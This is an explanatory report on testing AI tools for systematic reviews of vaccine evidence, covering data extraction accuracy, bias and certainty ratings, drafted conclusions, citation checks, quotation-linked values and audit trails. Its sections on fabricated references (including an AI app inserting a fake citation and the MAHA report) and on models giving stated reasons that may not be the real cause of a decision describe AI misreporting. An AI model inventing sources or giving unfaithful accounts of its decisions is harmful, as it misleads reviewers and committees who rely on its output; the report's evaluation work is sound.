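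The two studies may not define sensitivity in the same way. In the SWAR, precision was about 99 percent even though 9 to 11 percent of items were wrong. Judging by the published figures, about 790 of the roughly 840 errors in the AI-assisted arm lowered sensitivity and about 50 lowered precision. Either nearly all the errors were omissions, or the researchers counted wrong values as misses. Under the protocol for a similarly designed test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrong values count as misses.

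If CESAR counts only omissions, its 92 percent boundary is easier to reach than it looks from the SWAR's figures. The SWAR's AI-assisted arm would reach it if about a quarter of that arm's misses were wrong values rather than omissions, and the human-only arm would if about two fifths were. CESAR and the SWAR define a major error similarly enough to allow a more direct comparison.

Even so, the human-only result shows why one team's table shouldn't be treated as the truth. If the human-only answers had been the reference standard, a tool that made no mistakes would have scored about 89 percent. A fair test scores both the tool and the people against adjudicated answers. A review team may still demand more from a tool than people achieve, but if it considers 86.5 percent sensitivity unsafe, it should also worry about the reviews it already relies on.

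### Results from newer models

The SWAR used Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young people. Each study had 48 fields, for a total of 384. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 85 percent of them fully correct. Together, the two models took about an hour and cost $3.22.

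These scores can't be compared directly with the SWAR's 91 percent. No one corrected the models' answers before marking, and the marking was strict. The marker rated a correct average without its range, or a count without its percentage, as only "partially correct". On the other hand, the marker knew the answers came from AI, and the fields came from a review the same group had already published.

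Vivekanantha and colleagues say that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1 percent of fields, but the counts in their table add up to 339 of 384, or 88.3 percent. The difference matters because they suggest using disagreements between the models to decide what people should check. Both models gave partially correct answers in 28 fields, and both were wrong in another 15. If the two answers matched in any of these fields, a person who checked only disagreements would miss the error.

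Other recent results vary widely. The tool that Wang-Silvanto and colleagues tested had a mean accuracy of 73 percent, ranging from 58 to 88 percent between studies. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports 93.1 percent accuracy for otto-SR and 79.7 percent for people. The two-year programme reported median completeness of 92 percent and median accuracy of 100 percent. This resembles the pattern in the SWAR, where tables had many gaps but few false entries.

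The type of data explains some of this variation. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, ChatGPT-4o filled in 81.6 percent of background items without error but only 64.4 percent of outcome items. A tool's overall score can therefore rise if testers include more background items such as titles, countries and publication years. The score for the fields that enter the meta-analysis is the one to report first.

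Linking the fields correctly is harder still. To use an odds ratio of 0.29 from a booster study, a reviewer has to know the number of doses, the outcome and the statistical model it refers to. *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (2026) reports that language models extracted complete records with almost no reliability. The models reversed the roles of variables, attached numbers to the wrong analysis and merged separate results. If a model got each of a record's six fields right 90 percent of the time, independently, about 53 percent of records would be fully correct. A result near zero suggests that the models failed at linking the fields, which a field-by-field score can miss.

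A tool should also give the same answer when someone runs it again. In *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, researchers working on public-health reviews ran 116 fields through Llama 3 ten times and recorded how often the most common answer appeared. If eight of ten runs returned the same answer, that field scored 80 percent. A model that makes the same mistake ten times scores 100 percent, so this test can't replace checking accuracy.

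### How one wrong column changes a result

When trials measure an outcome on different scales, reviewers divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation, which describes how much individual people vary. The result is called a standardised difference. Many papers report the standard error instead, which describes how precisely the trial has estimated the average. For a group of *n* people:

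standard error = standard deviation / √*n*

Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group, and the vaccinated group scores 2 points higher on a quality-of-life scale. The standard deviation is 10 in both groups, so the standard error of each group's mean is 10 / √100, or 1. The correct standardised difference is 2 / 10 = 0.2, a small effect. If the tool enters the standard error as the standard deviation, it gets 2 / 1 = 2.0, an implausibly large effect for a vaccine on quality of life.

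Now suppose the review pools five such trials, all with a true standardised difference of 0.2, in a random-effects model.

| Trials with the mistake | Pooled difference (95% CI) | I² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.32) | 0% |
| One | 0.55 (−0.07 to 1.17) | 96% |
| All five | 2.00 (1.85 to 2.15) | 0% |

A mistake in one trial nearly triples the estimate and widens its interval enough to include zero. The high I² would at least prompt a careful reviewer to look at the odd trial. But if the tool makes the same mistake in every trial, the results agree perfectly, and the only sign of the mistake is the size of the effect.

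With 148 items per study, as in the SWAR, the five trials would contain 740 items. The mistake in one trial affects two items, one for each group, so a tool that got everything else right would still have an accuracy of 99.7 percent. Software can catch this mistake by comparing the standard deviations of trials that use the same scale. If one is about √*n* times smaller than the rest, someone should check the paper.

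### Rating bias and certainty

Reviewers usually judge randomised trials with RoB 2. They answer questions about the randomisation, departures from the assigned treatment, missing data, the measurement of the outcome and the choice of which results to report. An algorithm turns the answers into a proposed rating of low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer can override. ROBINS-I is a similar tool for non-randomised studies, including most booster studies. It adds questions about confounding, such as whether people who accepted a booster were healthier to begin with, and its worst rating is critical risk.

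GRADE comes later and applies to the whole body of evidence on an outcome. Reviewers can lower the certainty rating for risk of bias, disagreement between studies, imprecision, evidence that doesn't quite fit the question, or signs that some results were never published. An extraction mistake can therefore produce a wrong rating even if the reasoning is sound. In the example with one wrong trial, an I² of 96 percent would justify lowering the rating if the data were correct.

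Part of this work is finding facts. For example, if a paper mentions whether the trial used a central pharmacy to hide the allocation list, a tool's answer can be marked right or wrong. Li and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o mini on 58 trials, scoring the details they extracted about randomisation, allocation concealment and blinding, as well as study characteristics and numerical results. Across all these items, the models' answers were usually right but left out a lot. Prompts written for the medical topic raised recall by up to 15 percent.

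Rating a study's quality takes judgment as well as correct facts. For example, whether a 12 percent dropout rate could have changed a trial's result depends on who dropped out and why, and two competent reviewers may disagree. To find out where a model goes wrong, testers can score the facts it extracts, then give it the correct facts and score its quality rating.

*Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a study that tests AI tools only on screening and data extraction, so the study won't show how well they rate the quality of studies.

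### Why agreement with experts is a weak test

People apply these methods inconsistently. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* examined ratings of bias from participants dropping out of trials. It compared reviewers' ratings with their written explanations to see whether reviews gave different ratings for the same explanation. The inconsistency was serious enough to make trials hard to compare. Such ratings therefore don't provide a stable standard for training or testing a model.

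When a tool is tested against one expert's ratings, her errors can make a perfect tool score lower than one that copies her mistakes. Suppose each trial has one best rating out of three, and each expert chooses it 75 percent of the time, independently of the others. When an expert misses it, she is equally likely to choose either of the other two. Two experts will then agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59 percent, of trials. A perfect tool, which always gives the best rating, would agree with an expert on only 75 percent of trials, while a tool that copied her judgments exactly would agree with her on all of them.

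As in screening, raw agreement can also reward a tool that gives the same answer every time. Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A tool that always gives the same rating scores 0. If two experts each rate 60 percent of trials "some concerns" and use each of the other two ratings for 20 percent, they would agree on 44 percent of trials by chance alone. If they actually agree on 59 percent, their kappa is 0.27. A tool with a kappa of 0.27 might look useless to readers who don't know that the experts agreed no better with each other.

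The size and direction of a disagreement also matter. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Systematic Review Outcome Classifications in Medical Education?* tested ChatGPT on the Kirkpatrick scale, which sorts the effects of training into levels, from how participants liked it to what it achieved in practice. ChatGPT was not very reliable compared with the human reviewers, but when its ratings differed from theirs, they were often close. The authors point out that they measured agreement with one set of human judgements, not with an objective standard.

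For a vaccine committee, rating poor evidence as high certainty is usually worse than rating good evidence one level too low, so the test should count those errors separately. It should also compare the reasons for each GRADE rating. A tool and the panel may both arrive at "moderate", the tool because of imprecision and the panel because of confounding. If both concerns are valid, the rating should probably be lower.

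Testers can avoid some of the disagreement by making cases with known answers. For example, they could edit the report of a well-reported trial to say that the doctors enrolling patients knew which treatment came next. A tool that leaves its rating for randomisation unchanged has missed a serious flaw. Such cases test only clear faults, so several experts still need to judge the harder ones, and testers should report the experts' disagreements beside the tool's score.

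### Faults in drafted conclusions

A drafted conclusion can be wrong even when every number behind it is right. The European booster study from the start of the review process estimated 23 percent effectiveness against hospitalisation in people aged 80 and over, with an interval of −4 to 42 percent. A language model could turn that result into any of these sentences.

| Draft sentence | Fault |
|---|---|
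| Boosters cut hospital admissions by 23 percent in people aged 80 and over. | Overstated effect: the interval includes no benefit |
| Boosters may reduce hospital admissions in older people. | Dropped caveats: the comparison was with an older primary course, in one season |
| Boosters do not reduce hospital admissions in people aged 80 and over. | Absence of evidence reported as evidence of no effect |

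A more faithful version would read, "In late 2022, a first booster may have reduced hospital admissions among people aged 80 and over compared with an older primary course, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no benefit."

A reviewer can support a claim of little or no effect only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter. Suppose the committee decides in advance that it would recommend a booster if effectiveness were at least 10 percent. An interval of −4 to 6 percent would then justify saying that the booster makes little difference, but an interval of −4 to 42 percent would not, because it includes effects four times the committee's threshold.

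To test a tool's drafts, two people can split each conclusion into separate claims and compare every claim with the results table and the certainty rating. They count the three faults separately and grade them by consequence, as with extraction. GRADE guidance makes part of this check easier because it links wording to certainty. A treatment "reduces" an outcome if certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. A quotation attached to each value helps reviewers check the number, but they still have to judge the sentence in which the draft uses it.

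Human authors also change the strength of a claim without changing the data. The preprint of the SWAR, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, concludes that a language model "can improve accuracy of data extraction". The published version says only that AI assistance "may offer a viable, more efficient alternative" to human work. Both report the same accuracy and error rates. The stronger wording fits the overall error rate, but a reader could easily take it to mean fewer serious mistakes, and the rate of major errors differed by only 0.2 percentage points between AI-assisted and human extraction. A tool that summarised the preprint would probably repeat the stronger claim.

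Drafted text is harder to test at scale than extracted data. The two-year programme assessed 51,352 data points but only nine AI-written descriptions of tables. Even if all nine were faultless, they would be too few to show that serious errors are rare.

Testing a summary on readers can show whether they understand it. *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews* describes a randomised trial that assigned 465 adults to AI-assisted or human-written summaries and compared measures including comprehension, readability and trustworthiness. But readers who have seen only the summary can't tell whether it left out a caveat, so someone who knows the full review must check for that too.

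Some authors use AI to draft the text but reach the conclusions themselves. For *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a review of vaccinating pregnant women to protect their babies from a respiratory virus, Claude Opus 4.8 helped check the extracted data, compute the meta-analyses, and draft and edit the manuscript. The author made the risk-of-bias judgements and wrote that the model did not generate the scientific conclusions. This division is sensible but hard to maintain, because changing "may reduce" to "reduces" looks like a language edit but changes the conclusion. Authors can catch such changes by writing the main conclusion themselves before the model edits the text, then comparing the two versions word by word.

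## Tracing every statement to its source

Before a committee relies on a sentence in a draft, someone needs to trace it to the study behind it. It makes sense to confirm first that the cited paper exists, because that is the easiest check and comparing the sentence with the paper depends on it.

| Check | What software can do | What needs a reader |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Look up its title and identifier in several databases | Search by hand for anything the software can't find, such as a ministry report |
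| It is the paper described | Compare authors, title, journal and year with the database record | Decide whether a mismatch is a typing slip or a different paper |
| No journal has retracted it | Compare its identifier with a list of retractions | Read the notice and decide what it means for the review |
| The cited passage supports the statement | Confirm that the quoted words appear in the paper, and suggest a verdict | Read the passage and decide |
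| The statement keeps the passage's population, size of effect and caveats | Flag numbers, age groups and qualifying words that differ | Judge whether the difference changes the meaning |
| The draft has not left out contrary sources | List included studies that the draft doesn't cite, and run further searches | Judge whether those studies would change the statement |

### Finding the right paper

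Software can largely automate finding a paper, but it raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five reference checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were false or faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 bad ones. It also relies on three databases that contain little medical research, so it would be a poor choice for a health review.

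If only one reference in 100 were false, RefChecker would flag about 50 sound ones at the same rate. At two minutes each, a person could check them in under two hours, which is little time to spend on national guidance.

Checking that a reference's title is real isn't enough, because its other details may be wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education, gives an example with a real title and the right conference but four wrong authors and a page number on which no paper starts. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 contained invented details.

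Once the team has identified a paper, checking for a retraction is mostly automatic. PubMed marks retracted papers, and Crossref, which registers papers' identifiers, distributes the Retraction Watch database of retractions. The team should check when it adds a study to the review and again just before publishing the review, in case a journal retracts the study in between. A person still has to read the retraction notice to learn the reason, which could be that the data were invented or that the publisher printed the paper twice.

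A meta-analysis cited in the draft may include a retracted trial. Checking only the draft's own references would miss it, so the team should also check the studies in any meta-analysis the draft relies on.

### How common fabricated references are

In May 2026, The Lancet published an audit of medical references by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues. The audit covered 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers. The team checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title did not appear in any of PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

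About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that the rate was 57 percent higher in review articles than in other papers, which is worrying because guideline panels often start from reviews. Most of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but in one urology paper, 18 of the 30 references that investigators checked were fabricated. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, so a retraction check would not have flagged them.

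The audit probably undercounts fabricated references. It covered only the 77 percent of references that had a PubMed identifier, according to HealthDay (2026). An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried a wrong one. The team also didn't test how many fabricated references it missed, only how many of those it flagged were fabricated.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used a different method and found a much higher rate. They measured the share of references whose titles they couldn't find and subtracted the share from before ChatGPT. In PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27 percent of references by August 2025, roughly 20 times the rate in the Lancet figures for late 2025 (about 0.013 percent of the references checked). Their method can count references that have no identifier, but it doesn't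 establish that any particular reference is false, and some of the excess may be real sources that the databases don't cover.

Neither team could prove that AI caused the rise. The timing fits, because the rate was flat in 2023 and began to climb in mid-2024, and papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. But The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* notes that Topaz and colleagues don't rule out changes in indexing or more activity by paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers. Two authors appeared on 11 papers in one surgical journal that together contained 15 fabricated references, which looks more like a paper mill than carelessness with a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44). AI is therefore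 a likely cause of much of the rise, but this evidence can't show where a given reference came from.

Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app he was using to polish one of his own papers had inserted a fake citation. The citation got past several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it.

In a systematic review, fabricated references are a greater risk in the surrounding text than in the list of included studies. A reviewer who requests the full text of a nonexistent study will soon discover the problem. But authors can cite a paper in the introduction, or in a sentence about vaccine supply, without opening it.

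### False references in government health documents

In May 2025, a US presidential commission led by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. published its "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health, with more than 500 citations. NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Exist* identified seven sources that did not appear to exist. Katherine Keyes, listed as first author of a study of adolescent anxiety, said the paper wasn't real, and Harold Farber denied writing one on asthma drugs. Listed authors also told the news agency AFP that at least four of the studies did not exist, according to International Business Times' *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*.

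It is therefore well established that the report cited nonexistent studies, but AI use is only strongly suspected. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, explains that some web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", text that ChatGPT users have reported seeing in its output. This suggests that someone used ChatGPT for at least some of the references, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT invented the seven nonexistent studies. The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues" and declined to comment on whether the commission had used AI.

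The White House soon replaced all seven references. *‘Make America Healthy Again’ Report Cites Nonexistent Studies* (Kennard and Manto, 2025) reports that five of the replacements were completely different sources, and two were real studies by researchers who had been credited with the nonexistent ones. Some of the claims changed too. The first version said that 25 to 40 percent of mild asthma cases were overprescribed, while the revised version said only that there was evidence of overprescription. A review team that finds a false reference should delete the statement and start again from what the real studies report. If the team looks for a new source to fit the old statement, it will probably find one even if the statement misrepresents the evidence.

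The MAHA report also misused studies that do exist, which a reference checker would not catch.

| What the report used the study to show | What the study covered |
|---|---|
| Screen time affects children's sleep | College students |
| Therapy works as well as psychiatric medicine, or better | Antidepressants compared with each other and with placebo, but not with therapy |
| Antipsychotic prescriptions for children rose by 800 percent from 1993 to 2009 | An eightfold increase from 1995 to 2005 |

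The consulting firm Deloitte wrote a 526-page health workforce plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly 1.6 million Canadian dollars. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations that did not exist or appeared not to. Deloitte then said it had "selectively used" AI to support a small number of citations but had not used it to write the report, according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*.

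Deloitte also said that correcting the citations would not affect its findings, but one of the plan's claims relied on a study that doesn't exist. The plan said that financial incentives for staff save money in the long run, and cited a cost-effectiveness study by Martha MacLeod and others. MacLeod said her team had never done such an analysis and had never had the financial data for one. The incentives may still be worth paying for.

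### Citation precision and citation coverage

Two scores measure how well a draft's citations support it. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation coverage is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations.

Suppose a tool drafts this paragraph, citing studies A to F, which are made up for this example: "A booster reduced hospital admissions among people over 75 (A, B). Protection halved within six months, and a second booster restored it (C). Serious side effects were rare (D, E). The booster also prevented deaths (F). Care-home residents benefited most."

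| Statement | What the cited studies contain | Citations that support it | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer admissions over 75 | A found this; B studied only people under 50 | 1 of 2 | Yes |
| Protection halved; second booster restored it | C found the halving, but nobody in it had a second booster | 0 of 1 (partial support) | No |
| Serious side effects were rare | D and E both found this | 2 of 2 | Yes |
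| Fewer deaths | F measured antibodies, not deaths | 0 of 1 | No |
| Care-home residents benefited most | No citation | None | No |

Three of the six citations support their statements, so precision is 50 percent. Two of the five statements are fully supported, so coverage is 40 percent.

Precision rises to 67 percent if the evaluator gives C credit for supporting half of its statement. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which describes a way to train research agents, uses a similar rule. Its AI judge accepts a citation that supports "some key points" of the statement. This rule is too lenient for health guidance, because a committee may act on the unsupported half of a sentence.

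A tool can also raise its precision by citing less. If it deleted B and F, precision under the strict rule would rise from 50 to 75 percent, but coverage would stay at 40 percent. An evaluator should therefore report both scores and list the unsupported statements so that someone can correct them.

### What tests of research tools found

AI tools now invent papers less often when people ask for short lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* tested tools on cardiology questions and found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17 percent. All ten came after the 11th item on a list, and nine were on one broad, emerging topic. A team that asks for 22 papers on a new vaccine should expect the end of the list to be less reliable than the beginning.

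Citing a real paper that doesn't support the statement is now the more common problem. The table shows results from three tests, whose scores aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Field and tools | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025) | Summaries of earlier research; search agents and commercial tools | Best scores, from an agent using Claude: precision 70%, coverage 76%. OpenAI's DeepResearch: no more than 50% and 60% |
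| *OpenBioRQ* (2026) | Unsolved biomedical questions; recent AI agents | Almost every cited paper existed, but 15.9% of the real ones did not support the claim |
| *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) | Research papers; one small model with 4 billion parameters | At best, about 58% of cited claims had support |

An AI judge can wrongly accept or reject a citation as support for a statement. In *OpenBioRQ*, the judge (GLM-5.1) read only the title and abstract of each cited paper, so it could reject a citation whose support was in a results table or accept one whose abstract left out an important limitation. In *DeepScholar-Bench*, text written by people also scored rather low, and the researchers say those scores underestimate how verifiable it is. Before a review team relies on a judge's scores, two people should check a sample of its verdicts against the full papers.

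The *DeepScholar-Bench* results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. But even at 95 percent precision, a draft with 200 citations would contain about ten that didn't support their statements.

### Linking each value to a quotation

Checking a statement is much faster if the tool shows the exact passage it used. EviStreams, an open-source platform that supports the American Dental Association's guidelines, does this for data extraction (Kosuri, Bhosale and colleagues, *EVISTREAMS*, 2026).

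An expert first describes each field in the form and can add hints about where to look, examples, and rules such as using the number of people analysed instead of the number enrolled. She tries the form on three to five papers and corrects the instructions. The language model then returns each value with a verbatim quotation, which a reviewer can open on its page in the original PDF. For tables, the software first identifies each row, for example by drug and dose, and then fills in the rest, which should make misplaced numbers less likely.

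Two reviewers check the values without seeing each other's answers, and a third person settles disagreements. A reviewer who changes a value attaches her own quotation, and the platform keeps both versions. Both reviewers see the AI's answer first, so both may accept the same mistake.

Kosuri and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 125 studies from completed reviews of four topics: ibuprofen for children after surgery, tests for mouth cancer, antibiotics in jaw surgery, and gum disease treatment in people with diabetes. They scored the values with F1, which combines precision (*P*) and sensitivity (*S*):

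F1 = 2*PS* / (*P* + *S*)

Scores ranged from 0.74 to 0.90 and varied more between topics than between models. The instructions for each field often mattered more than the choice of model. Full instructions beat a bare description in 40 of 51 comparisons, usually by a little. But on the form for mouth-cancer tests, Claude scored 0.72 with full instructions and 0.25 with a bare description. The team had refined its instructions on papers from the same reviews it used for scoring, so scores might be lower on a new review.

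The team also examined 1,003 mismatches between the models' answers and the reference answers, from a sample weighted towards difficult fields. About two thirds came from ambiguous fields or from problems with the reference answers or the scoring. Another 298 were model errors. In 138 of these, the model left out a value or a whole row, and in 160 it took a value from the wrong context, such as another treatment group or time point.

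These tests scored only the values, so they don't show how often a quotation supports its value. They also don't show whether reviewers who see quotations work faster or catch more errors, which would be easy to test by giving some reviewers the quotations and others only the values.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

A quotation may give a reviewer false confidence in a value taken from the wrong context. Suppose a review needs hospital admissions at six months from a trial with 500 people in each group. The tool returns 34 admissions in the booster group and 50 in the control group, and quotes the paper: "Hospital admission occurred in 34 boosted participants and 50 controls." The quotation is accurate and contains both numbers, but the previous sentence in the paper shows that these are the results at three months. By six months, the numbers were 60 and 62.

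The risk ratio is 0.68 with the three-month figures and 0.97 with the six-month figures. A reviewer who compares the number only with the quotation will approve a 32 percent reduction when the right answer is 3 percent.

A quotation can also come from a paper's introduction and describe somebody else's study, or the sentence after it may say that the effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for earlier infections. A table cell is especially easy to misread without its row and column headings.

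The tool should therefore show the whole paragraph, or the table with its headings and footnotes. Before accepting a value, the reviewer should confirm which group, comparison and time point it belongs to. For the main results, she should also check the rest of the paper for anything that weakens the claim. A second AI model could suggest such passages, but it may miss some.

The six-review test of Claude averaged 148 items per study. At that rate, eight studies would contain 1,184 items, and checking them all at 30 seconds each would take about ten hours. A team with less time should start with the values that enter the meta-analysis and the sentences that a committee might quote.

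### Looking for the studies a draft leaves out

A draft can have perfect citation precision and coverage and still be unfair. Suppose a review includes eight studies of hospital admissions, five in which a booster helped and three in which it made no clear difference. If the draft cites only the five, every citation may support its statement.

Software can catch this omission by comparing the draft's references with the review's list of studies for that outcome. A reader then decides how the other three studies affect the conclusion. They may deserve less weight because they were small or badly designed, but the draft should say so instead of leaving them out.

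Studies missing from the review's list are harder to find, and asking another AI search tool is not enough. Lau and Golder compared Elicit with conventional searches in four reviews (*Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*). Most of what Elicit returned was relevant, and it found some studies that the conventional searches had missed, but it missed too many relevant studies to replace those searches. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes an early 2025 test of four research agents on what eye measurements reveal about general health. The agents did not consistently include the most important papers, so the researchers gave them a list of essential ones. Current agents may need less help, but a team can supply such a list only if it already knows the field.

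The team should search for evidence against the most important statements. It can look in trial registries for finished studies without published results, and ask an expert who doubts the conclusion to name the best study against it. If that study is missing from the draft, the team should find out whether the search missed it, the screening tool excluded it or the drafting tool left it out, because the same fault may have kept out other studies.

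## Keeping a record that others can check and repeat

When a study is missing from a draft, the team can find out why only if they kept a log as they worked. Reviewers call this log an audit trail. A good one lets an outsider reconstruct how each result came about without relying on anyone's memory.

### What to record

The table lists what a screening log should contain, with entries for an invented cohort study of COVID-19 boosters.

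| Field | What to record | Entry for the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| Search string and date | The full string for each database and the day someone ran it | PubMed, string 4, 2 March 2026 |
| Records retrieved | The number from each database, the number left after removing duplicates, and an identifier for each record | 10,000 after removing duplicates; this study is record 4127 |
| Model and version | The exact version name and how the team reached the model | Model X, version of 12 January 2026, programming interface |
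| Prompt and settings | The full text of every prompt version, the settings and the batch size | Prompt 3, temperature 0, 100 records at a time |
| Raw output | Everything the model returned, before other software processed it | "EXCLUDE. Rule 2." |
| Reason given | The model's explanation | Participants are younger than 75 |
| Source passage | The words that support the reason, and where they appear | Abstract: "adults aged 50 years or older" |
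| Human change | The old decision, the new one and the reason | None |
| Name and time | Who ran, checked or changed each step, and when | A. Silva ran the batch on 9 March at 14:10; nobody opened the record |

The model's raw output matters because other software usually turns it into a decision. Yamoah and colleagues' program looked for a 0 or a 1 in the model's answer, then for words such as "include", and counted the study as excluded if it found neither. Someone who saw only the final decisions couldn't tell which studies the model had excluded and which had answers the program couldn't read.

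Logs of data extraction and drafting need the same fields, with a value or a sentence in place of the screening decision.

### Following one exclusion through the log

Suppose that in June an expert asks why the draft leaves out a large cohort study. The study reports hospital admissions separately for people over 75, and the protocol includes any study with separate results for that group.

The review's analyst first finds the study among the retrieved records, so the search worked. The screening entry shows that the tool excluded the study under rule 2 of prompt 3, "exclude if participants are younger than 75". The quotation from the abstract is accurate, and the exclusion follows from the rule.

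The fault was in the rule. Prompts 1 and 2 used the protocol's wording and kept any study that reported results for people over 75. On 6 March a team member shortened the prompt and changed its meaning, and the review lead approved the new version the same day. Either of them could have noticed the change by comparing the new prompt with the protocol.

A third person also had a chance to catch the mistake. On 11 March she checked a random sample of 300 of the 8,500 exclusions. The sample didn't include record 4127, but it did include seven other studies excluded under rule 2. She marked all seven as correct because she compared them with the prompt and not with the protocol.

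The log also helps the team repair the damage. It shows that the tool excluded 212 records under rule 2, and a person can rescreen those in just under two hours at 30 seconds each. Without the log, the team would have to spend about 71 hours rereading all 8,500 exclusions.

### Why a stated reason may not be the real one

*Testing the utility of GPT for title and abstract screening* notes that the model explained each decision as instructed, although its inner mechanism is largely unknown. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, the model then writes a reason that fits it. A reason written first can influence the verdict, but something else in the abstract may have shaped both.

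Suppose the booster study took place in care homes, and the model tends to exclude care-home studies. The prompt has a rule about age but none about care homes, so the model may give age as the reason for excluding the study. To test this, the analyst can change "aged 50 years or older" to "aged 75 years or older" in the abstract and run the model on the edited version several times. If the model still excludes the study, age was not the only cause.

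The stated reason for an exclusion is still useful. If it is true and the protocol makes it sufficient grounds for exclusion, the exclusion is correct regardless of how the model reached it. But the stated reason is a poor predictor of what the model will do next. Correcting the age rule might not make the model include the study, so the team has to rerun the affected records and check the results.

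### Three ways to test whether a result holds up

People use the word "reproducible" for three different things.

| Test | What someone does | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat run | Runs the same system on the same records again | The output is stable |
| Reconstruction | Gives another team the log and asks it to reach the same result | The log is complete and the team left out no steps |
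| Independent method | Answers the same question with different people, searches or tools | The conclusion doesn't depend on one way of working |

A review can do well on one test and badly on another. For example, two careful human teams will rarely keep exactly the same abstracts, but they may well agree on whether boosters reduce hospital admissions.

An audit trail is mainly meant to let others reconstruct how a review was done. This often fails even without AI. When specialists in Hamilton and colleagues' study reran published searches, they got different counts. Figalová and colleagues published the records, prompts, model outputs and analysis code from their screening test, so anyone can recalculate their results from the saved outputs, although running the models again might produce different ones.

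An independent method gives a vaccine committee the most reassurance, but it can take nearly as much work as a second review. Having a second model screen the same records takes less. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026) did this with models from DeepSeek and Mistral, neither of which received the other's answers, and had people settle the disagreements. The paper warns that agreement between the models mainly shows consistency and is not an independent measure of accuracy.

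### What 96 percent agreement can hide

Suppose a team runs a tool twice on the same 1,000 records. Each run includes 100 of them, and 80 records appear in both sets.

| | Second run included | Second run excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **First run included** | 80 | 20 |
| **First run excluded** | 20 | 880 |

The runs agree on 960 records, or 96 percent. By chance alone they would agree on 82 percent (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so Cohen's kappa is:

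κ = (0.96 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.78

The second run dropped 20 of the 100 records included in the first and added 20 others. Both figures still look good, and a summary would show no change because each run included 100 records. The team should compare the two lists and have someone read the 40 records that changed.

Figalová and colleagues compared two GPT-5.4 runs, which agreed on 91.7 percent of records (a kappa of about 0.83). The first run kept 493 records, and the second dropped 39 of those and added 55 others.

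Many teams try to prevent such changes by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each piece of text, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hida, Ribeiro and Yahata (2026) ran 12 models five times each at temperature zero on 518 papers from two software-engineering reviews. The models rated each paper from 1 to 7 on every inclusion criterion. Agreement between the five runs ranged from 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 1.0, which is perfect agreement, for Llama 3.3 70B.

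The perfectly stable Llama model was not the most accurate. On one of the two reviews, it made the right decision for 66.8 percent of papers, while a tool that excluded every paper would have been right for 67.6 percent.

Yamoah and colleagues' small model also gave identical answers in three runs, so it missed the same three relevant studies each time. The runs used different temperatures, but the program always picked the most likely next piece of text, so temperature could not have affected the answers.

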